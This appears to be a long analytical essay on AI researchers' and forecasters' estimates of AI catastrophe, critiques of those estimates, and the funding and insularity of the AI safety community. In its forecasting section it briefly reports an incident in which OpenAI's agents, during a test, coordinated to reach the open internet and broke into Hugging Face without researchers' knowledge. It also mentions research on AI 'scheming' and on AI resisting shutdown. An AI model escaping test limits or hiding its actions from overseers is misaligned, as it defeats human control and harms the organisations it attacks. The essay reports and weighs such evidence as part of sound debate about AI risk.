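Much of the disagreement seems to come from different views on whether anyone will build AGI soon, or with current methods. O'Donovan and colleagues report a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The academics Field surveyed were similarly doubtful, while the safety researchers he surveyed leaned towards thinking that existing methods could produce it. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who believed AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who didn't believe it was inevitable were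 five times as likely as those who did to name hype.

A researcher who expects current methods to stall can accept every step of the argument about misaligned superhuman AI without worrying much about it. Opinion could therefore shift quickly if systems built with current methods kept improving, and the UCL answers are already more than two years old.

The AAAI survey also found that 77% of respondents would rather design AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly. This has little bearing on extinction risk, because respondents had to choose between the two priorities, and an "acceptable" balance is hard to reject however dangerous one thinks AI is.

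### Whether learning the arguments causes concern

Field also asked his respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with almost any goal would try to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew no more than the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) A majority, 58%, were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

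The people who knew least about these ideas were the least worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not having read the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If he is right, the AI safety community could win over some of its critics by explaining its research better.

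But the link could easily run the other way. Researchers who already find AI alarming have more reason to look up instrumental convergence than those who think of AI as a tool, just as people who are afraid of flying may read more about plane crashes because of their fear.

The sample makes this hard to untangle. Safety researchers made up 9% of it, or eight to ten people. Their job requires them to know the vocabulary, and most of them presumably took it because they were worried. In the whole sample, 23% knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, or 20 to 26 people, so the 15% is three or four people. If eight of the people who knew the term were safety researchers and none of those eight agreed with the statement, then about a quarter of the others who knew it agreed, and the gap with the 41% shrinks by more than a third.

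Field calls the overall link strong, but the only correlation he gives in the text is modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). He also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that worry about AI comes from not understanding how it works, but neither that inference nor Field's is safe.

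Field's survey included an experiment. Halfway through, he gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, then asked again for their views on the statements. Three were warnings: a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of technology in general, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Because he assigned the texts at random, any difference between the groups afterwards would have to come from the texts or from chance.

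Respondents moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that hearing the arguments quickly changes researchers' minds, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, only a shift of roughly half a point on the five-point scale would have been detectable. The respondents also spent just five minutes with an excerpt, which is different from knowing the literature.

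AI Impacts' much larger survey suggests that any effect of learning is small. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave probabilities that were similar to those of the rest or only somewhat higher, and even that difference could exist because worried people think about the subject more.

Some of Field's respondents also clearly knew the arguments and rejected them. One wrote that intelligence and autonomy are separate things, and that language models have no motives of their own. Another objected to extrapolating from trend lines, arguing that by the same logic Moore's law would eventually give us transistors smaller than the smallest possible length. Better explanations wouldn't convince these people, although evidence about what AI systems do might. Testing the idea properly would require giving randomly chosen researchers several hours of the strongest material from both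 sides, then asking for their views again months later.

### Researchers on automating their own work

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that do AI research. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. An AI that is good at this work could help build a better successor, which could build a better one still. If each round went faster than the last and the process no longer needed people, researchers would call it an intelligence explosion.

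Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, the researchers said it would amplify every other risk, since faster progress brings all the dangers closer. In 17, they feared that AI would develop faster than institutions could adapt or people could understand it. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way, though 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth, for reasons such as limits on computing power or data.

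Twenty out of 25 is far above the UCL survey's 3%, and how the team chose its interviewees explains much of the gap. It found seven through their papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops on related work, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Of the 182 people it invited, 157 did not take part. The interviewers also spent most of an hour asking about this one risk. Field and colleagues don't claim that there is a consensus in the field. In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) is less careful and writes that researchers at top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than about automating any other. His interviewees included seven current and four former employees of such companies, too few to support that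 claim.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave, and especially for the contrast between company and academic researchers. Those at the leading companies (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The nine academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. A PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't tell in advance which ideas those will be. But one professor said he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

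All the company researchers said that their colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI and were encouraged to. Academics described the subject as close to taboo. One PhD student said that people who raise it at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another believed that most AI researchers never think about it.

Either group could be the better judge. A former company researcher argued that insiders have watched the systems improve year after year while arguments for an imminent limit proved false. Company staff may also see new models before anyone else. But some interviewees pointed out that people who believe in rapid progress are the ones who leave universities to join these companies, and that companies with investors to please have reasons to exaggerate. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember decades of broken promises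 about AI. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they have considered the danger and found it unlikely. A taboo on discussing the danger would also tend to lower the number who mention it in an open survey.

Working for a company doesn't seem to make researchers more worried in general. Karanam notes that in the UCL survey, about 3% of respondents in both industry and academia named existential risk. Respondents in firms were more likely than others to name hype (7% against 4%) and to say that the public worries too much about AI. The survey counts any company that employs an AI researcher as a firm, and few of those companies are trying to build AGI. The reason researchers at the leading companies think differently is probably specific to those companies.

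### How fast AI should develop

Researchers don't agree on whether AI should develop more slowly. AI Impacts' respondents were split over this in 2023, as Gizmodo reported. In the UCL survey, about four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025), which leaves about three in ten in the middle. Tech Brew overstates this result by presenting it under the words "Slow down", because a researcher who is happy with the present pace could also reject "as quickly as possible".

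Field asked 111 people when AGI should be built, with four options from "never" to "as fast as possible", and found little agreement between or within professions. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Respondents' answers were correlated with their beliefs about control. On the five-point scale, those who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 1.8 among those who thought AGI should never be built.

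Expecting AGI does not by itself make researchers cautious. UCL respondents who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment more often than those who disagreed, but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Only 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named such a worry, so they may not be the same people who wanted fast development. People who believe AI will become extremely powerful have more to hope for as well as more to fear. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. In the UCL survey, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks.

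Oversight has more support than slowing down. Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' effects. O'Donovan and colleagues also mention a survey of 1,013 AI experts by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which the experts, like the public, wanted more regulation.

Field and colleagues asked the 25 interviewees about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. A limit such as "no autonomous self-improvement" is too vague to enforce, but one that inspectors can measure, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger it stands for. One interviewee added that red lines set too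 early would block useful work and those set too late would be useless.

Almost all of the interviewees preferred some form of transparency, such as requiring companies to report how much of their own research they have automated, which outsiders might not otherwise find out. Ten of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view expected companies to keep the models that are best at AI research for internal use, mainly because selling them would help competitors catch up.

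## What forecasters and safety leaders estimate, and whether the estimates are evidence

The Forecasting Research Institute has put questions about AI catastrophe to superforecasters as well as experts, because knowing how AI systems work doesn't make someone good at predicting their effects on the world. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, give lower probabilities than the experts, and leaders of the AI safety community give far higher ones than either group. Some critics think none of these figures is evidence about the danger.

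### The 2022 tournament

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the results with the institute's staff, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked in teams through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and could win money for accurate answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the experts were supposed to supply the knowledge and the superforecasters the skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good estimates. On most of the risks, the two groups did not converge.

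The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, a partly machine-written reference page. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. (The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) wrongly attributes the 0.38% to both superforecasters and experts.) Individuals differed far more than the two medians do. Excluding seven answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

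Some participants have since complained about the debate. One said some teammates made little effort. Another suspected that many people treated Toby Ord's estimate of 10%, which the background material mentioned, as the highest respectable answer and didn't want to go above it. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, whom it chose because they disagreed strongly. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The gap is so wide partly because the institute selected participants for their disagreement.

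The disagreement more likely comes from background assumptions, such as how often warnings of unprecedented disasters turn out to be right, than from one side missing an important fact. If a missed fact were the cause, months of paid discussion should have brought the two sides closer. In the podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged that both groups might be wrong. He valued the figures mainly as a published starting point that lets other people say where they disagree.

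### The expert panel in 2026

Since June 2025 the institute has also run a panel that regularly answers new questions about AI. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

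Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive (now over 800 million) die within five years. The experts also answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median answer | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
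|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The first two rows come from Insider.gr, a Greek business site relaying a Bloomberg article, and the last two from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

These estimates count a catastrophe that kills a billion people and spares seven billion, so they are not estimates of extinction. Participants described several routes to such a catastrophe, including engineered diseases and a nuclear war that AI helps to escalate. One participant thought human decisions would be the most likely cause of deaths on that scale, with AI in a supporting role. The 5% must therefore be higher than these experts' probability of sudden extinction, perhaps much higher. It also excludes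 futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, which AI Impacts' direct questions include.

The institute's summary doesn't report the public's answer to this question, but it does for a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median member of the public thought this 35% likely, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Superforecasters think mass death from AI is less likely than experts do, but they think serious accidents are more likely, so they are evidently not complacent about AI in general.

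Superforecasters' estimates of the risk of mass death from AI have hardly changed since the tournament, when the median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Four years later the figure is 2.4%. The two groups of superforecasters may not be the same people, which could hide a small shift, but AI progress since 2022 has not caused a large one. The panel answered before July 2026, when OpenAI found that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

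*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems, rather than people, estimate the chance of AI disasters of different sizes. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These systems learned from human writing, including human forecasts, so their rough agreement with the panel is weak confirmation at best.

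### What safety leaders expect

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit, a small meeting for leaders in the field. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

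The question didn't mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad. A third did not count disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. So the respondents were estimating different things, and the 25% is not a median estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone.

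The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of AGI, which they defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert said 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The institute's definition leaves out physical work but requires AI to beat top professionals. The leaders gave earlier dates for AGI and higher estimates of risk than the experts, but among the leaders themselves the two were only weakly related. Their correlation was −0.25, so the dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

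Selection explains much more. Hardly anyone makes a career of preventing a catastrophe they consider negligible, so the field contained few sceptics even before the organisers sent invitations. One critic of the survey added that the organisers invite people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, which he guessed covers about 30% of thinking on the subject. Other commenters named groups that such a meeting tends to miss, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. Some of those campaigners are more pessimistic than the attendees. Selection has surely raised the median far above what a random group of AI researchers would give, but it may also have excluded some of the highest estimates.

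Volcanologists are selected in the same way, since most of them presumably think volcanoes are worth worrying about, but people don't ignore them for that reason. Volcanoes erupt often enough for people to learn which volcanologists know what they are talking about. Critics of p(doom) dispute whether estimates of AI catastrophe can be tested in any comparable way.

### The argument that the numbers are guesses

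Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the best-known version of the critics' case in July 2024. They reposted it in September 2026, with a new introduction, as Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). In outline, it goes:

1. A probability has no authority by itself. If a government restricts people because of one, it owes them an explanation of where the number came from.
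2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only from past cases, from a theory, or from personal judgement.
3. No past cases are similar enough to extinction by AI.
4. No tested theory describes how it would come about.
5. Nobody can show good judgement about it, because forecasters never find out whether they were right.
6. So governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

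The first premise is about legitimacy more than accuracy. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would act before asking for their evidence. They think people forget to ask for evidence when the subject is AI because most probabilities we see, such as the chance of rain, come from a method somebody has checked.

The third premise concerns the reference class, the set of past events a forecaster uses to work out how often something happens. A car insurer, for example, can look up how often drivers of a certain age in a certain city have crashed. For AI extinction, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can be used to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.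 They admit that every reference class involves some judgement, so this is a matter of degree. Even the break-up of the Soviet Union, though, can be compared with many other collapses of states.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a deadly asteroid because asteroids follow known physical laws. An AI catastrophe would also depend on the decisions of companies, governments and the AI systems themselves, for which no such laws exist.

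That leaves judgement, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found a way to check. Harford summarises the method as pinning the forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting, but points out that it has limits when the forecast is that everyone dies. Forecasts of rare events are hard to check even when people would survive the events. Suppose Anna gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, Ben gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. Ben looks like the better forecaster, but if Anna's estimates were right, there was still a 37% chance that no disaster would happen (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

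The philosopher Carissa Véliz reaches a similar view because the estimates vary so widely. She cites a group of nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200, far above the superforecasters' figures, and says that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She adds that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but if we are clueless, we have no more reason to believe 0.38% than 30%.

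Premises 3 to 5 are convincing about precise figures, since nobody has a method that can distinguish a 3% risk from a 0.4% one. The step from these premises to the conclusion is weaker, because governments often act on dangers whose probability they can't calculate. For example, several countries spend heavily on preventing a nuclear war between superpowers, though there are no past cases from which to estimate its probability.

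Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject forecasting in general or accuse forecasters of dishonesty. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its panel and considers it extremely valuable. In Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they also defend calculations about pandemics. In 2019, an international report warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that preparing would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that governments neglect such warnings because voters reward spending on relief, not on preparation. Pandemics have happened many times, so forecasters can use past ones to justify their estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is impossible for AI extinction.

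### Whether anyone could prove the claim wrong

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the claim itself as well as to the numbers. She told CNN, in an article that Scripps News carried in September 2026, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or able to be shown wrong by some observation, and that claims that aren't falsifiable resemble religious arguments.

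The claim that AI will kill everyone by 2036 would be proven false if anyone were still alive in 2037. A forecast that puts the chance at 10% is much harder to test. It implies a 90% chance that humanity survives, so survival would hardly count against it.

Khlaaf's complaint is strongest against forecasters who won't say how the deaths would happen. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told CNN that the danger is an AI that can start from almost nothing and devise methods that people haven't imagined. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, called this kind of appeal "handwaving" and wants a chain of measurable evidence before anyone legislates. When the pessimists name a method, he and Khlaaf can argue with it. Xing notes that instructions for chemical weapons are already public,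 but controls on materials still keep the weapons rare. Khlaaf notes that nuclear facilities are cut off from the internet.

Soares has a point, because you can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict any of the winning moves. But that confidence comes from a huge number of games between grandmasters and ordinary players. Nobody has watched a superhuman AI compete with humanity, so Soares has to argue for each step toward his conclusion, and people can test some of those steps.

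### Why some estimate may still be needed

A government that does nothing about AI extinction risk has also judged that the risk is too small to justify acting. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to making that judgement when they remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Alien invasions have no reference class either, and ignoring them is still reasonable. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to their essay by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities at least let others check how accurate a forecaster was, which they can't do if someone says only that AI "could be catastrophic".

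A decision may also need much less precision than the critics assume. Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit of money and would halve the risk of a disaster that would cost 1,000 units. The rule is worth having if the probability of the disaster is above 0.2%, the point at which the expected saving equals the rule's cost (0.5 × 0.002 × 1,000 = 1). A minister doesn't have to choose between the safety leaders' 25% and the panel's 5%, because both are far above that threshold, and even 0.38% exceeds it.

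This reply works only for cheap measures. If the rule cost 50 units, the threshold would be 10%, and the policy would depend on which forecaster the government believed. A long halt to AI development would be very expensive, and the people who would bear the cost can fairly ask why the government believed one group of forecasters over another. The reply does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise in that case.

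The other good reply is that people can check some steps in the argument for catastrophe before any catastrophe happens. These include the predictions that AI systems will keep becoming more capable, that some will pursue goals nobody gave them, and that some will work around the controls on them. Forecasters can also be judged on smaller disasters. If AI kills thousands of people a year by 2030, those who expected no such deaths will have lost credibility on the larger question too. The Forecasting Research Institute has worked on a method called conditional trees for finding the most useful early signs. Forecasters estimate how much their probability of catastrophe would change if some nearer event did or didn't happen, then pay most attention to the events that would change it most.

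Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions too, so evidence can settle part of their dispute with critics. They view AI as a "normal technology" that will spread slowly and stay under human control. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that events have already refuted some of their predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including that AI progress has strict speed limits and that people could control a powerful AI without aligning it.

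### Who has predicted AI progress well

Superforecasters and experts both did badly on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. For all the AI advances in the tournament that did happen, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki.

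These averages make the forecasts look worse than they were, because they cover only advances that happened. If a forecaster gives ten events a 10% chance each, about one should happen, and checking only that one would make it seem that she had underestimated it. A fair score would also include the advances that didn't happen. Still, the experts did better than the superforecasters on the same events, and giving a 2.3% chance to something that happened is a large error.

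AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, they kill everyone. AI progress has so far been slower than in the scenario, and its authors came to expect a slower pace. In January 2026, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo gave an 80% range of 2027 to 2195 for the arrival of superintelligence, with a 10% chance that it comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later. His co-author Eli Lifland's range was 2028 to 2165.

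Zvi argues in *AI #194* that if 2027 passes without superintelligence, people who merely gave that year a real chance should lose a little credibility, as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have done if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a serious chance when others gave him almost none. The arithmetic supports this. Someone who gave superintelligence by 2027 a 10% chance thought it 90% likely not to arrive, and someone who gave it a 1% chance thought so with only slightly more confidence, at 99%. Someone who gave it an 80% chance should lose much more credibility. However, *AI 2027* is a vivid story with a year in its title, and some readers who took it as a firm prediction will not have looked up the ranges its authors gave.

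### From capabilities to extinction

A good record of predicting AI progress is a reason to trust someone's forecasts of further progress, but extinction depends on more than that. Someone would have to build a sufficiently powerful system, it would have to pursue goals that conflict with human survival, people would have to fail to stop it, and nobody could survive the result. Forecasters who were right about the Mathematical Olympiad have shown skill only at predicting the first of these. Similarly, a physicist in the 1950s could have predicted the power of future hydrogen bombs exactly and still have been badly wrong about whether there would be a nuclear war.

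The 2026 panel gives a rough idea of how much the first step matters. When the institute told its experts to assume rapid progress, their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 5% to 10%, and Insider.gr reports that the superforecasters' probability also about doubled. So a superforecaster who accepted that she had greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress, and changed no other view, might move from 2.4% to about 5%. That is still well below the safety leaders' 25%. The leaders' question was broader because it included disempowerment, but much of the remaining gap probably comes from disagreement about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it.

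Nobody has a long record on those later steps, although evidence about them has begun to appear. According to Insider.gr, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to reach the open internet during the test in which they broke into Hugging Face, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. That supports the prediction that AI systems will sometimes act outside the limits their developers set. It is much weaker evidence that people would fail to stop a more capable system. Some of the panel's forecasters expect warning events to lead to protective rules long before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and they could reasonably count this incident as one of those warnings.

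## The AI safety community and its critics

The safety leaders whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25% belong to a small community with its own forums, donors and training programmes. Critics say its members have talked each other into believing in the danger, or that donors and AI companies have too much influence over them. Some of these criticisms are reasons to doubt the danger itself, and others only affect how far to trust the people who warn of it.

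### From web forums to company teams

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in a 1960 essay, decades before the AI safety community existed, that machines might come to dominate people as they became more capable. The community began about 25 years ago, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many prominent researchers say his writings, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to join the field. Many of them post their work on LessWrong, a web forum for "rationalists", who try to reason with fewer biases.

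A few established academics took up the subject too. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and in 2016 Stuart Russell founded a research centre on AI alignment at Berkeley.

Most of the money came through effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with given resources. Its members first focused on causes such as malaria nets, and later ranked AI among their top concerns. The movement's largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who provide most of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy) money. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that their foundation gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million in 2017, and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021.

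Companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI attracted safety researchers by offering more resources than universities could. Other researchers set up non-profits, such as Redwood Research and METR, which tests the leading companies' models. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years.

### Size and funding

About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, by a count that relied mostly on the organisations' websites. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. A similar count in 2022 found about 400 people. The 2025 figure is rough, since it leaves out many university researchers and several Chinese institutes but includes some people who work on other questions about AI. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would be smaller than Anthropic's staff of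 5,300, a figure reported in WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future donations, implies that the field received about $217 million in 2025. Transformer reports that Coefficient had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the risks of very powerful AI. If Coefficient spent that evenly over about two years, and both sources count the same kinds of work, it supplied roughly half of the field's money in 2025.

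Giving has since risen sharply. *AI safety funder bulletin* says that Coefficient is more than doubling its AI safety donations in 2026, and that Longview, another large funder, has already tripled its own. Much more may come from people at Anthropic, which has sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price. The donation model assumes that $6.84 billion a year will eventually be available for AI safety, over 30 times the 2025 total, and estimates that the field couldn't spend that much until 2033. But the co-founders may not fulfill their pledges, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

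### Ahmed's study of the community

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher in information studies, and colleagues examined how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe the community as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and its own methods of deciding what is true. They analysed four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

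They illustrate their argument with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people discuss how AI will shape the future. The discussions persuade her to make a career of reducing AI risk. She gets a job building language models at a company, and in her spare time reads safety papers on the same forums. Eventually she notices that the community that influenced her big decisions also influences journalists and governments.

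Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon gives a student a reason to change careers, and the papers she later writes may persuade other students. Prizes can have a similar effect because the funder chooses the question and the judges. Members also share moral assumptions from effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a major moral priority.

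This account of how an idea spreads is believable, but true ideas spread this way too. Medical students also join societies, read what their teachers recommend and apply for grants from people who believe in medicine. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately excluded other communities, including AI ethics researchers, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed or more biased than other fields. They present it as necessary for evaluating the community's claims, a more modest aim than refuting them.

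The description of a later podcast interview with Ahmed, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, is harsher. It calls the field a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and traces much of it to American hostility to China. The charge about China fits some advocates of an AI race much better than it fits MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China jointly lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence.

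### Insularity

Many AI safety researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and some live with, date and hire people from the same circle. Alex Altair, who recently recruited a research team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Thirteen professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who averaged 15 years in fields such as law and technology, called entering AI safety their most complicated career change.

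Many of these researchers also avoid peer review. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal and one of Field's co-authors, asked researchers outside universities why they don't publish at the usual conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal parts do, keep rediscovering existing methods.

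Transformer also quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The paper warns that researchers who already fear rogue AI may read too much into what a model does, as the ape researchers did with their animals. It adds that a small group of people who know each other wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming.

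This criticism bears on whether the community's claims are true. If ten researchers learned from the same essays and check each other's work, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of ten people who reached the same view independently.

AI safety researchers reply that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Researchers in the community also point out that peer review in computer science is often poor, and that some reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. Mainstream AI researchers also post their papers online before review.

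These are good reasons to publish early, but they don't make the results more reliable. A researcher in a hurry can post a paper today and pay a sceptic to look for flaws in it next week. A better answer to the charge of groupthink is that members of the community disagree with each other. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition than expected to the community's standard views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. However, interviews with 17 insiders can't show that the community welcomes people who think the danger is imaginary.

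### Dependence on a few donors

Organisations that study AI risk often depend on one donor for much of their budget. Coefficient gave Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, $22.7 million in October 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its article on insularity.

A donor can bias a field without asking anyone to change a result. Suppose a donor pays 20 researchers who think AI might kill everyone and none who doubt it. All 20 may be honest, but they will look for different things than doubters would, and nobody will have the time or money to look for what they missed. The criticism is therefore a reason to be careful with the field's research as a whole, but it isn't evidence that a particular experiment is wrong. Other researchers can check that by repeating the experiment.

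Supporters reply that government agencies have shown little interest in paying for alignment research, so without these donors it often would not have been done. The number of large donors is also growing, but much of their money comes from the same industry. The technology news site TNW observes that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on what AI companies are worth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent, who is generally optimistic about the companies, thought the chance was not that low and passed on an AI model's estimate of 10%.

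Another respondent suggested that a stock market crash might not matter, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. This is only partly reassuring, because a crash could ruin the donors without shutting down the most capable models, which would still need testing.

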